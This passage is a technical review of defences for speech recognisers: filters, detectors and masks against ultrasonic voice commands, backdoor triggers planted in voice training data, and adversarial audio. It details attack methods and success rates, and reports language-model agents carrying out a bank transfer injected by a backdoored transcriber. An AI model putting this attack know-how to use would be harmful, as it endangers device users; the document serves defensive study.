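1. The analogue filter removes frequencies above 24,000 Hz, and the converter then takes 48,000 samples per second.
2. Software applies a low-pass filter to the 48,000-sample recording, with a cut-off below 8,000 Hz.
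3. Software keeps every third sample.
4. Software removes whatever else lies outside the chosen speech band, such as rumble below 300 Hz.

Without an analog filter before the converter, high frequencies can also reappear as lower ones during digitization. Resampling functions in audio software normally include the digital filter needed before the sample rate is reduced, but code that only keeps every third sample does not. A developer can check for this filter by feeding in a 21,000 Hz tone and looking for a 5,000 Hz tone in the output.

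The filter's steepness also matters. If the final band ends at 5,000 Hz, the dangerous frequencies are those from 11,000 to 21,000 Hz, because they fold into it. A sixth-order Butterworth filter with a cut-off of 7,000 Hz reduces a tone at 11,000 Hz by only 24 dB. Lowering the cut-off to 5,000 Hz raises the reduction to 41 dB, so it makes sense to apply the speech band's upper limit before dropping samples rather than at the fourth step.

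### What a filter can remove at each point

| Position of the filter | What it can remove | What it can't remove |
|---|---|---|
| In the air, in front of the microphone | Ultrasound, before anything turns it into speech | Attacks played as audible sound |
| Between microphone and amplifier | Ultrasound that the amplifier would turn into speech | Speech already created in the microphone |
| Between amplifier and converter | Ultrasound that would alias in the converter | Speech created in the microphone or amplifier |
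| Between converter and resampler | Recorded high frequencies that would alias in resampling | Anything already moved into the speech band |
| After the resampler, or in the features | Sound that is still outside the speech band | Anything already moved into the speech band |

Once the features reach the model, filtering is no longer possible, and the only option left is to reject the recording. Filters late in the chain still help against sound that stays at high frequencies, such as an ultrasonic trigger in training data, which doesn't rely on non-linearity.

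### Stopping ultrasound before it is converted

Based on the table, the best option seems to be a filter in front of the microphone, or a microphone that barely responds to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues propose two designs, neither of which they tested. The first is a microphone of this kind, and they cite the iPhone 6 Plus as evidence that it is possible. The second is a circuit that sits before the analogue filter, detects ultrasound carrying speech, recovers the speech and subtracts it from the signal.

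Such changes are difficult to make to existing devices. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) points out that manufacturers usually build microphones into closed chips, and that an external electronic filter would need its own sound sensor and power supply. It instead proposes a small piece of 3D-printed resin that fits over the microphone and contains hollow chambers that resonate with ultrasound and absorb it. Conventional chambers each cover a narrow range, so blocking 16,000 to 40,000 Hz would take about 13 of them. Placing the chambers 0.1 mm apart makes them interact and widens their range, so three are enough, with a total volume of 0.795 cm³.

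In controlled tests on nine devices, the resin filter blocked three inaudible attacks in every case. The tests stayed within the distances at which earlier studies had found those attacks effective, so they are weaker evidence of protection against an attacker with stronger equipment. *MetaGuardian* treats a filter as adequate if it lets through about a fifth of the ultrasound. If that fifth refers to amplitude, squaring reduces the unwanted speech to 4% of its former amplitude, a loss of 28 dB. An attacker could undo that loss with ultrasound of five times the amplitude, at least until the attacker's loudspeaker became audible.

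*SUAD* uses the microphone's flaw to block the attack. The phone plays a faint disturbance at around 18,000 Hz. On its own, the disturbance remains high-frequency noise, but when an ultrasonic command arrives, the two signals mix in the microphone and the command is garbled. This blocked more than 98% of attempts for each of three attacks at 50 cm, and ordinary spoken commands still worked. However, the phone has to play the sound all the time, and children may hear it. Zhang and colleagues avoided 18,000 to 20,000 Hz in their own attack because children may hear those frequencies.

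### Looking for the trace of the squared term

A developer who can't change the hardware can check a recording for signs that it came through the squared term, which produces m²/2 alongside the voice signal m. If we treat the voice as a single tone whose loudness varies, m = a(t) cos(2πgt), then m²/2 contains a(t)²/4, a slow signal that rises and falls with the loudness of the speech. This signal lies below 50 Hz, where real speech has almost no energy.

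Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on differences between normal and converted recordings, and it classified all 14 test recordings correctly. But that result is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 81%, and every recording was of a synthetic voice saying "Hey Siri".

LipRead, the detector from Roy, Shen and colleagues, was tested on a much larger set of recordings, with five hours of human commands and seven hours of attacks. It measures the energy below 50 Hz, how closely that energy follows the voice, and whether the waveform leans towards positive values, as it should in an attack because m² is never negative. The paper gives its precision (the share of alarms that were real attacks) as 97% in one place and 98% in another, and its recall (the share of attacks it caught) as 98% and 99%.

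Roy and colleagues also examined how an attacker might evade detection. The attacker could play −m²/2 as ordinary low-frequency sound to cancel the trace inside the microphone. This requires a nearly exact match, which is difficult because low frequencies and ultrasound travel through a room differently, in ways the attacker can't measure from outside. The attacker could instead add noise below 50 Hz so that the energy there no longer follows the voice, but this would raise that energy to a suspicious level. The researchers made 4,000 attempts to get both measures low at once, 3,500 with random noise and 500 with more careful distortions. Some attempts came close enough to real speech that the researchers added the third measure. With all three measures, detection was about as good with injected noise as without it.

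The same people designed the detector and the attempts to beat it, and they acknowledge they have not proved that the trace is impossible to hide.

Air absorbs ultrasound faster than audible sound, so an ultrasonic command should be noticeably weaker at the far side of a device with several microphones. A check based on this difference worked well until the researchers aimed two synchronised beams at the device from opposite sides, which evened out the difference, and they discarded the idea. EarArray, a detector from 2021, relies on the same property of air and detected 99% of attacks, according to the survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023). A developer would need to test EarArray against two beams before relying on that figure.

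According to *MetaGuardian*, detectors that look for particular features of the signal often fail in practice because microphones differ across devices in sensitivity and frequency response.

Frequency limits can remove evidence that other defenses need. A band-pass filter that starts at 300 Hz removes the range below 50 Hz, which two of LipRead's three measures depend on. LipRead therefore needs an unfiltered copy of the recording, as does a detector of synthetic speech. If a service receives only telephone audio, this evidence is probably already gone.

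The high end of the spectrum has the same problem. Some detectors compare the speech with any ultrasound left in the recording, since the two should rise and fall together. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined this on three devices, using sound between 17,000 and 22,000 Hz from an ordinary loudspeaker. The Redmi Note 12 kept the high frequencies, so a comparison was possible in principle. The iPhone 14 Pro and a commercial microphone filtered them out only after the speech had formed, which removed the evidence a detector would need but didn't stop the attack. On those two devices, the attack got the language model behind the microphone to answer a forbidden request in 78% of attempts, compared with 68% on the Redmi.

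Newer detectors are designed to handle differences between devices. *Learning Normality is Enough* (Li, Ji and colleagues) presents NormDetect, which learns to reconstruct normal speech and flags recordings it reconstructs poorly. On 383,320 test samples from 24 devices, its equal error rate was 2.23%. At that setting, it would miss about one attack in 45 and reject about one genuine command in 45, and a regular user would notice the rejections. *MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUC of 98% across sensors, recorders, phones and tablets. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal recording.

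Outside developers often can't install any of these detectors. According to *MetaGuardian*, smart speakers from Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei don't give other companies access to the recorded audio, so only the manufacturer can add a detector to those devices.

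## Frequency limits against hidden triggers in voice training data

A frequency limit works very well against the published triggers that lie outside the band it keeps. Other published triggers are changes to the speech itself and share its frequencies.

### A tone above the speech band

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) used the kind of trigger that a frequency filter is best suited to remove, a 21,000 Hz tone. They added it to a few recordings in Speech Commands, a collection of one-second recordings of single words, and changed the labels of those recordings to "off" or "on". They then trained three neural networks on the result. Poisoning less than 1% of the training set gave an attack success rate of about 100%, while accuracy on clean recordings hardly changed. In most experiments they poisoned at most 80 recordings, or 0.59% of the ten-word training set.

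The set-up made the attack easy. Speech Commands recordings have 16,000 samples per second, so they contain nothing above 8,000 Hz. The researchers converted them to 44,100 samples per second so that they could include the tone. The tone was then the only sound in the upper 64% of the frequency range.

For the same reason, a low-pass filter at 8,000 Hz would remove the tone without affecting any speech. Koffas and colleagues say the attack fails at sampling rates below about 40,000 samples per second (strictly 42,000 for a tone at 21,000 Hz) and that a low-pass filter could also stop it, though they didn't test one. A developer who correctly converts every recording to the usual 16,000 samples per second therefore removes the trigger. Up to 80 wrong labels remain, which should do little harm among more than 13,000 correct ones.

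The attack is still a risk for systems that keep the higher sampling rate, which some commercial speech services accept and music classifiers need. The researchers also ran a poisoned model on a phone and played the tone through home cinema speakers. The attack worked more than 80% of the time from up to a metre away, but only when nobody was talking, because speech drowned out the tone.

### One filter against five triggers

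In *Bloodroot*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared several triggers under the same filter, a sixth-order low-pass with a 3,800 Hz cut-off. They poisoned 1% of a ten-word version of Speech Commands, with "left" as the attacker's chosen label, and measured how often each trigger worked with and without the filter.

| Trigger | Success rate, no filter | Success rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| "Ultrasonic" pulse | 97.26% | 1.28% |
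| Change of audio style | 90.52% | 5.14% |
| Raised pitch with a short high tone | 92.62% | 9.52% |
| Watermark, standard | 95.09% | 44.58% |
| Watermark, tuned for the attack | 93.85% | 53.49% |

The filter nearly eliminated the first trigger, but it is doubtful that the trigger was ultrasound. Recordings at 16,000 samples per second can't contain ultrasound, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they made the pulse. They may have converted the recordings to a higher rate, as Koffas and colleagues did. But they report that the pulse caused noticeable distortion and lowered a computed speech quality score that covers only frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Ultrasound would do neither, so at least part of the trigger was probably audible. The 1.28% is good evidence that the filter stops a high-frequency trigger, but not necessarily an ultrasonic one.

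Chen and colleagues don't report how accurately the models recognise benign audio with the filter on. This is a serious omission, because a filter that ruined the recogniser would also produce low attack success rates. The filter also ran only when the models were in use, so none of them had learned to work without the frequencies it removed.

The first row helps interpret the others. If the filter removed the pulse completely, the model received ordinary filtered speech and labelled it "left" only 1.28% of the time. The comparison is rough because each trigger had its own model, but it suggests that filtering alone doesn't lead models to label speech "left", and that the watermarks caused most of the 45% and 53%.

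A watermark is a faint pattern that identifies a recording without audibly changing it. Chen and colleagues used AudioSeal, a neural network that adds watermarks designed to survive resampling, compression, noise and equalisation. A low-pass filter is a form of equalisation, so it's unsurprising that about half of the attacks (53%) got through. That rate is enough for an attacker who can try again, since two independent attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time, although some recordings may fail however often the attacker plays them.

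The owner of a set of recordings could use the same backdoor as a watermark, and later use the trigger to show that a company had trained a model on the recordings without permission. A developer may therefore find watermarked recordings in a dataset that nobody meant to poison.

### Raised pitch and borrowed voices

The raised-pitch trigger comes from Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*. They raised the pitch of each poisoned recording by five semitones, which turns a voice at 150 Hz into one at 200 Hz, and hid a short high-pitched signal in the loudest part of the recording. The signal is an obvious target for a filter, but the higher pitch isn't, because many people speak at 200 Hz.

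To test whether the attack would survive a filter that removed the signal, Cai and colleagues gave their poisoned models recordings with only the raised pitch. The attack still succeeded 65% of the time with ten words and 71% with thirty. Both rates are far above the 9.52% that Chen and colleagues measured for the same type of trigger.

Cai and colleagues left out the signal but kept all the speech, while Chen and colleagues' filter also removed the speech above 3,800 Hz. Chen and colleagues' model had learned the trigger from full-range recordings, so it may no longer have recognised the raised pitch in filtered ones. It may also have stopped recognising much else, but the benign accuracy that would have shown this is missing.

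Filtering both the training data and later inputs is better for ordinary accuracy, but it may give less protection than the 9.52% result suggests. Filtering the training set removes the high signal but leaves recordings with a raised pitch and the label "left". A model can learn to link the pitch to the label without the high signal. When Cai and colleagues trained models with the raised pitch as the only trigger, the attack succeeded 73% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Those recordings had their full frequency range, and nobody has published the same test with filtered ones, but pitch survives a telephone line well enough that a model could probably still learn the link.

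Likewise, a model trained on filtered recordings could learn whatever part of the watermark remains, which might raise the success rate above 53%. Filtering removes a trigger completely only if the trigger lies entirely outside the band and the filter is steep enough.

Cai and colleagues' other trigger is a particular person's voice. They used voice conversion software to make poisoned recordings sound like that person, and the attack succeeded 97.57% of the time on the model they used for testing defences. They didn't test a filter against this trigger, reasoning that the change affects the whole recording. That reasoning is probably right for recognising words, although limiting recordings to a narrow frequency band removes some of what makes a voice distinctive.

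Checking labels is more promising against both triggers. The attacker relabelled the poisoned recordings as "left", so an independent recogniser that detects "stop" or "yes" in them will reveal the mismatch, whatever the pitch or voice. Ten listeners judged 98% of the sampled raised-pitch recordings and all of the converted ones natural, so a reviewer who doesn't compare the words with the labels is likely to miss the poisoned recordings.

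### Inaudible triggers within the speech band

A sound can be inaudible because it is ultrasonic or because it is too quiet. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger between 0 and 8,000 Hz that is weaker than the background noise. Its signal-to-noise ratio, with the trigger as the signal and room noise as the noise, was below −3.54 dB, so its amplitude was less than about two-thirds of the noise's. A phone or laptop can play the trigger because it uses ordinary frequencies.

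The attack exploits the fact that recognisers process a spectrogram much as they process a picture. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, with stripes of different widths. Models are more sensitive to some of these patterns than to others, and a pattern to which a model is very sensitive can affect it even when extremely faint. The stripes extend over the whole spectrogram, so a low-pass filter, which removes the high frequencies at the top, leaves the same stripes in the rest.

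With about 2% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time when the researchers added the trigger digitally and 81% of the time when they played it through the air. Accuracy on clean recordings fell by less than 1.72%. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack also got past defences based on audio processing. Listeners can't find the poisoned recordings by ear, but in the data-poisoning version the attacker still has to change the recordings' labels, so a label check might again catch them.

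### Changing when frequencies arrive

A frequency limit changes how strong each frequency is. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger that alters phase and leaves those strengths almost unchanged. In a wave A sin(2πft + φ), the phase φ sets where in its cycle the wave starts. Two recordings can contain the same frequencies at the same strengths and still differ in phase, and people often can't hear the difference.

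The trigger is an all-pass filter, which lets every frequency through at full strength but delays some more than others. If the filter shifts the phase by φ(ω) at angular frequency ω = 2πf, the delay is

τ(ω) = −dφ/dω.

This is called the group delay. With the published settings, the formula gives a delay of about 12 milliseconds at 4,000 Hz, 2 milliseconds at 3,400 Hz and less than 0.2 milliseconds at 1,000 Hz. The words remain clear, and Whisper's word error rate rose only from 6.48% on clean recordings to 6.73% on altered ones.

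This works even on models whose input contains no phase, probably because they divide a recording into short frames. Delaying sound at 4,000 Hz by 12 milliseconds moves some of it into a later frame, which changes its strength within each frame but not its total strength over the whole recording.

Xiong and colleagues attacked models that identify which of 251 people is speaking. They poisoned 5% of the training recordings by applying the filter and labelling them with a target speaker's name. The attack success rate averaged 97% across three models and two datasets. They then processed the inputs in two ways. Each cell shows benign accuracy, then attack success rate, for LibriSpeech recordings.

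| Processing in use | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.89% / 99.70% | 99.56% / 98.71% | 99.33% / 94.89% |
| Low-pass at 3,400 Hz | 13.59% / 98.92% | 13.39% / 96.82% | 94.13% / 98.21% |
| Resampling to 8,000 per second | 10.32% / 91.81% | 9.98% / 78.40% | 55.60% / 96.72% |

The filter greatly reduces the accuracy of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector on clean speech and seems to leave the attack intact. But the high attack success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the filtered models name the target for clean speech from other people. ECAPA-TDNN misidentified the speaker in 86% of filtered clean recordings. If it named the target for most of them, it would do the same for recordings with the trigger, and its 98.92% attack success rate would be little evidence that the backdoor still works. If its errors were spread evenly over the 250 wrong names, it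 would name the target for only about 0.35% of clean recordings, and the trigger would account for nearly all of the 98.92%.

Xiong and colleagues don't report how often ECAPA-TDNN names the target for filtered clean speech. They measured a rate of 0.20% for unfiltered clean speech, so repeating the test with the filter would have been simple. A model that is right 14% of the time is useless for a voice lock, and if it also identifies nearly every visitor as the target, it is dangerous even when nobody plays a trigger.

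The result for RawNet3 is much clearer. RawNet3 correctly identified 94.13% of filtered clean recordings, so it could have mistaken at most 5.87% of them for the target. With the trigger, it named the target 98.21% of the time, so the backdoor survived the filter in at least this model. The evidence from resampling is weaker. RawNet3 named the target for 97% of resampled recordings with the trigger, and even if all its mistakes on clean recordings had named the target, they would explain only 44 of those 97 percentage points.

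Why the backdoor survived is less clear. The delay is strongest at 4,000 Hz, and both kinds of processing remove or weaken sound around that frequency. The smaller delays below 3,400 Hz may have been enough to trigger the backdoor, or the low-pass filter, whose steepness the researchers don't report, may have left enough sound around 4,000 Hz. All three models trained on the full frequency range, so retraining them on filtered speech should restore much of their accuracy, but it is not known whether this would weaken the backdoor.

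Randomly disturbing the phase left the attack's success rate above 93% for all three models. Fine-tuning ECAPA-TDNN for 50 passes over 5% of the clean data also hardly reduced it. Reversing the exact phase change cut the success rate to 0.10%, but a defender would need to know the attacker's settings to do that.

### When the trigger is a person's own voice

An attacker who uses voice conversion as a trigger must still process the audio before the model receives it, whereas Krčo and colleagues used a natural voice that needs no processing. The telephone-band filter weakened their backdoor, but too inconsistently for a developer to rely on it, and noise and echoes weakened it less.

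This attacker needs more control than one who only uploads poisoned recordings, because they carry out the fine-tuning themselves. They first train the model to tell speakers apart, then train it to link one speaker to the chosen output. Two minutes of real recordings of the victim plus 18 minutes of cloned speech were enough for the attack.

A false transcript can do further damage when a software agent acts on it. In one experiment, a backdoor in a poisoned Whisper model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript of whatever the victim said. Four language-model agents in a simulated bank then received the transcripts. Depending on the agent, they carried out the transfer for 48% to 82% of the transcripts that contained the request.

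Further training on clean speech was a much better defence than a filter, at least for Whisper. Krčo and colleagues tested it on backdoors tied to the voices of two actors, using either VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches) or VoxCeleb (celebrity interviews). The table shows the attack success rate before and after.

| Model and victim | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the victim | After VoxCeleb with the victim |
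|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

A developer who adapts Whisper to a new task might therefore remove the backdoor without knowing it was there. The backdoor in Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that takes audio directly, was harder to remove. Only recordings of the victim removed it completely, and a developer who doesn't know who the victim is can't be sure of including them. Two victims are too few to show how typical either result is.

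Voice anonymisation is closer to input filtering, because it removes the speaker's identity from every recording and keeps the words. Krčo and colleagues tested two methods. McAdams anonymisation, which shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation, left attack success rates of 3% to 13%. ASR-BN, which transcribes the speech and generates a new recording in a different voice, reduced them to practically zero.

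Neither method stopped an adaptive attacker. When the attacker included anonymised recordings of the victim in the fine-tuning data, success rates rose to 74–99% with McAdams and 53–91% with ASR-BN. The ASR-BN result is surprising if the new recording contains nothing of the original voice. Either some trace of the speaker, perhaps in the timing, must survive anonymisation, or the poisoned model must have learned to react to the anonymiser's artificial voice. In the latter case, the backdoor would also activate for other people whose recordings pass through the same anonymiser.

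ASR-BN is also an odd choice for protecting a speech recogniser, because it needs a second recogniser. If the developer trusts the second one, using its transcript would be simpler.

### Filters that adapt to the recording

A Wiener filter estimates how much noise each frequency contains and turns down the noisiest ones, rather than applying a fixed frequency limit. *Ouroboros* (2026), which describes an attack on software that removes noise from speech, compares a low-pass filter with a Wiener filter. The low-pass filter left the attack success rate at 99.88% and lowered the speech quality score by 15%. The Wiener filter reduced the success rate to 44.42% and lowered the quality score by 4%.

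*SpeechGuard* takes this further by learning what to remove. It uses a time-frequency mask, a grid with one value for each frequency in each frame of the spectrogram. Multiplying the spectrogram by the mask keeps the cells where the mask is 1 and deletes those where it is 0. A band-pass filter is equivalent to a mask that is the same in every frame. A learned mask can vary between frames, so it can delete a half-second whistle at 2,000 Hz and keep speech at that frequency the rest of the time.

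The ideal mask follows a simple rule. If X(t, f) is the speech at time t and frequency f, and N(t, f) is the trigger, then

M(t, f) = 1 if |X(t, f)|² > |N(t, f)|², and 0 otherwise.

The mask keeps a cell if the speech in it is stronger than the trigger. The defender can't apply this rule directly to a new recording because the speech X and the trigger N are mixed together. Instead, a neural network learns to predict the mask from the mixture.

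The complete defence has two stages:

1. The software makes copies of each input, mixes a different recording into each copy at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, and runs them through the model. The output for clean speech tends to vary between copies. If the output hardly changes, a trigger is probably controlling it, and the software flags the input.
2. The network predicts a mask for each flagged input. The software applies the mask, reconstructs the sound and gives it to the recogniser again.

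The designers tested three triggers on two models and two collections of single spoken words, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Without the defence, every attack succeeded at least 97.9% of the time. The ranges below cover the four combinations of model and collection. The last column shows what happens to clean recordings that the first stage flags by mistake.

| Trigger | Success rate after masking | Correct word recovered | Accuracy lost on clean recordings |
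|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.8–2.9% | 61–87% | 14–36 points |
| Environmental noise, such as a whistle | 0.4–6.5% | 86–93% | 6–11 points |
| 6,000 Hz tone | 1.1–9.4% | 91–95% | 0.6–9 points |

The designers call the 6,000 Hz tone ultrasonic and inaudible, although 6,000 Hz is well within human hearing. A fixed low-pass filter at 5,000 Hz would weaken or remove this tone without any detection or training. The mask is more useful against the whistle, because a fixed filter would miss the whistle if it were within the speech band. Random noise covers the same frequencies as speech, so filtering it out also removes many of the words.

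The first stage also missed between 0% and 10% of inputs with a trigger, at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs. In one case with environmental noise, it missed 6.5%, and the mask failed on 1.5% of the rest, so about 8% of attacks would succeed. The defense has little effect on ordinary users, because only the wrongly flagged 5% of clean recordings go through the mask.

The masks depend on assumptions that the harder triggers don't meet. SpeechGuard is designed for attackers who put triggers where there is little speech. A watermark is weaker than the speech almost everywhere, so the ideal mask would keep nearly all of the watermark. Raised pitch is part of the speech and can't be separated from it. The phase trigger would probably also get through, because the software changes only the strength of each cell and reuses the input's phase when it reconstructs the sound.

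Training the network is also difficult because it needs about 100 caught recordings with the trigger, each with a clean counterpart. The designers say that the counterpart typically has the same label. The poisoned model gives the attacker's answer, so a defender would have to find out which word the speaker really said and then find a clean recording of it. Two people saying "stop" differ in timing and pitch, so comparing their recordings would give a rough mask at best. The results may be worse for a defender without the untouched originals.

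The first stage looks more widely useful than the masks because it doesn't depend on where the trigger lies. Koffas and colleagues suggest a similar check against their tone trigger. It might also detect the phase trigger, which Xiong and colleagues found very robust. When they mixed in other speech at 5 dB, benign accuracy fell to 49.2%, but the attack still succeeded 88.2% of the time. The check looks for this pattern, in which a model keeps naming the same person while its other answers become much less accurate. Xiong and colleagues didn't try the check, however, and the 2024 evaluation of SpeechGuard didn't include an attacker who knew about the method. Such an attacker could try to train a backdoor that switches off when other sounds are present. The check also suits models that choose from a fixed list of words or speakers better than it suits transcription, because a good recogniser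 should give the same transcript for clean speech despite a little background noise.

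## Frequency limits against manipulated recordings at the input

An attacker who plants a backdoor has to choose the trigger before training ends, so a filter the developer adds later may block it. With adversarial examples, the attacker can recalculate the added sound to suit a filter once they know about it.

### Attackers who didn't know about the defence

In an early test in 2018, a course project at the University of Colorado applied a low-pass filter to adversarial recordings made with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. DeepSpeech returned the original label for 90.11% of the filtered recordings. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) reports this figure and adds that the filter noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary speech.

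Rajaratnam and colleagues used a band-pass filter as a detector instead. They gave each recording to a model that recognises short command words, once unfiltered and once filtered, and flagged the recording if the two answers differed. They tested this on 1,800 ordinary recordings and 1,800 manipulated by a different attack, which finds its changes by trial and error. The filter wrongly flagged about 1% of the ordinary recordings but caught 40.6% of the manipulated ones. The five other kinds of processing they tried all caught more, and one form of speech compression caught 88.5%.

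Combining all six methods raised the share of attacks caught to 91.2%. The attacks that still got through tended to use lower frequencies. They raised the recording's average frequency by 988 Hz, compared with 1,176 Hz for the attacks that were caught. The researchers suggest that an attacker could therefore evade detection by concentrating the added sound in the frequency range of speech.

Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, added random noise to a recording instead of removing sound, making the noise a little louder each time until the model changed its answer. A model can usually recognise ordinary speech through a fair amount of noise, while an adversarial example depends on precise small changes and tends to fail sooner. A recording is therefore suspicious if a little noise changes the answer.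 The first stage of SpeechGuard checks for the opposite sign, because a backdoor tends to survive more disturbance than ordinary speech does.

They ran the test with noise at all frequencies and with noise in each of four bands, each 2,000 Hz wide, then trained a classifier on the five results. The classifier detected 93.5% of attacks, and 91.8% of its alarms were correct. Noise at all frequencies did nearly as well by itself (93.1% and 89.8%), so targeting particular bands added little.

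The 91.8% also overstates how well the classifier would work where attacks are rare, because nearly half the test recordings were attacks. The figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of ordinary recordings. If one recording in 1,000 were an attack, the classifier would raise about 85 false alarms for every attack it caught. The attacks weren't designed to evade the noise test, so the researchers don't claim that it would stop an attacker who adapted to it.

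In the same year, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) described an attack that many speech filters would let through, although it was not designed to evade them. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, they aimed to make adversarial examples that still worked after a loudspeaker played them and a microphone recorded them. Because this equipment can cut off some frequencies, they limited the added sound to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. They also designed it to withstand echoes and background noise.

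They hid three phrases, including "open the door", in two pieces of music. For every combination of phrase and music, they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the hidden phrase in all ten playbacks, both from a loudspeaker about half a metre away and over FM radio. They didn't test a filter, but one that keeps frequencies from 300 to 5,000 Hz would not remove anything they added.

### A band-pass filter against an adaptive attacker

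Eisenhofer and colleagues measured how well a band-pass filter works against an attacker who takes it into account when calculating the added sound. They attacked Kaldi models trained with different bands, using 20 recordings against each model. An attack counted as successful only if the recogniser produced exactly the text the attacker wanted.

| Band kept | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio of successful attacks |
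|---|---|---|
| 300–7,000 Hz | 18 of 20 | 7.82 dB |
| 300–5,000 Hz | 18 of 20 | 7.55 dB |
| 300–3,000 Hz | 11 of 20 | 7.27 dB |
| 500–7,000 Hz | 20 of 20 | 8.45 dB |
| 500–5,000 Hz | 17 of 20 | 7.90 dB |
| 500–3,000 Hz | 12 of 20 | 7.39 dB |

Limiting the input to 300 to 5,000 Hz, the estimated voice range, stopped only two of the 20 attacks. Lowering the upper limit to 3,000 Hz stopped nine and raised the word error rate by about half a percentage point. That is a good trade-off for the defender, although with so few recordings, the attacks' true success rate in the narrower band could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

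Narrowing the band made the attacks less likely to succeed, but the successful ones were barely louder. The drop from 7.82 to 7.27 dB means that the added sound had about 7% more amplitude relative to the speech. The attacker moved this sound into the remaining frequencies.

The averages may understate how much harder the attacker's task became, because they leave out the failed attacks, which might have needed the most noise. On the other hand, the researchers stopped each attack after 1,000 rounds of adjustment, half the maximum in their main experiment, so some of the nine attacks that failed in the narrow band might have succeeded with more rounds.

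### Removing sounds that people can't hear

A band-pass filter doesn't stop an attacker from hiding quiet sounds among the speech. Dompteur, a version of Kaldi modified by Eisenhofer and colleagues, therefore also filters out sounds that people can't hear. This second filter uses a model of human hearing from the MPEG-1 standard, which accounts for three effects. People can't hear a sound below a certain volume, which depends on the sound's frequency. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. It also hides quieter sounds at its own frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds afterwards, and very briefly beforehand.

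From these effects, the software calculates a hearing threshold H(n, k) for each frequency k in each frame n of the recording. It compares the threshold with the actual level S(n, k) and builds a mask:

M(n, k) = 0 if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise.

The software deletes every cell of the spectrogram where M is 0. The setting Φ, in decibels, controls how strict the filter is. Suppose a sound has a level of 30 dB and the threshold at that point is 25 dB. With Φ = 0, the filter keeps the sound because people should be able to hear it. With Φ = 6, the sound would have to exceed 31 dB, so the filter deletes it. Unlike the learned mask in SpeechGuard, this mask doesn't need examples of attacks.

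The main experiment used 50 recordings of about five seconds each and a band-pass filter from 200 to 7,000 Hz. The attacker wanted the recogniser to transcribe every recording as "send secret financial report". The researchers first tried an existing attack that hides its added sound below the hearing threshold. It never worked against Dompteur because the filter deletes the sounds the attack relies on.

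They then built an adaptive attack that took both filters into account. They ran it with four different step sizes for each recording and kept the successful version with the least noise.

| System and attack | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, hidden attack | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack without hiding | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
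| Dompteur, Φ = 3 dB | 50 of 50 | 0.85 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 13 dB | 2 of 50 | −13.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

Removing only inaudible sound didn't stop any of the adaptive attacks. Their success rate fell only when the filter also removed sounds that people can hear. At 12 dB, it removes sounds with up to four times the amplitude people need to hear them, according to the hearing model. Some of those sounds carry information about the words, so the filter also makes the recogniser less accurate. The word error rate was 5.90% for ordinary Kaldi, 6.10% with the filter at 0 dB and 7.83% at 14 dB. Raising the setting from 0 dB to 14 dB therefore took the filter from no protection against this attacker to apparently complete protection, while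 adding fewer than two errors per 100 words.

Attacks may still be possible at 14 dB, even though none of the 50 attempts succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that other recordings or sentences might work. In a separate test, the attacker needed more noise to fit more speech sounds into each second, up to about 12 per second. A short command hidden in a long recording may therefore need less noise than the sentence in the main experiment.

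The success rate also varied with the type of recording. At 12 dB, attacks that started from birdsong succeeded five times out of 50, those from music three times and those from speech twice.

In other ways, the test made the attack easier than it would usually be in practice. The recordings went straight into the recogniser without passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, and the attacker knew every parameter of the model.

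### What the 24.33 dB measures

Eisenhofer and colleagues' headline figure of 24.33 dB is the difference between the 8.71 dB average for hidden attacks on ordinary Kaldi and the −15.62 dB average for attacks on Dompteur at 12 dB. The headline figure depends on just two recordings for the Dompteur average, because only two attacks succeeded at 12 dB, with ratios of −13.56 dB and −17.69 dB.

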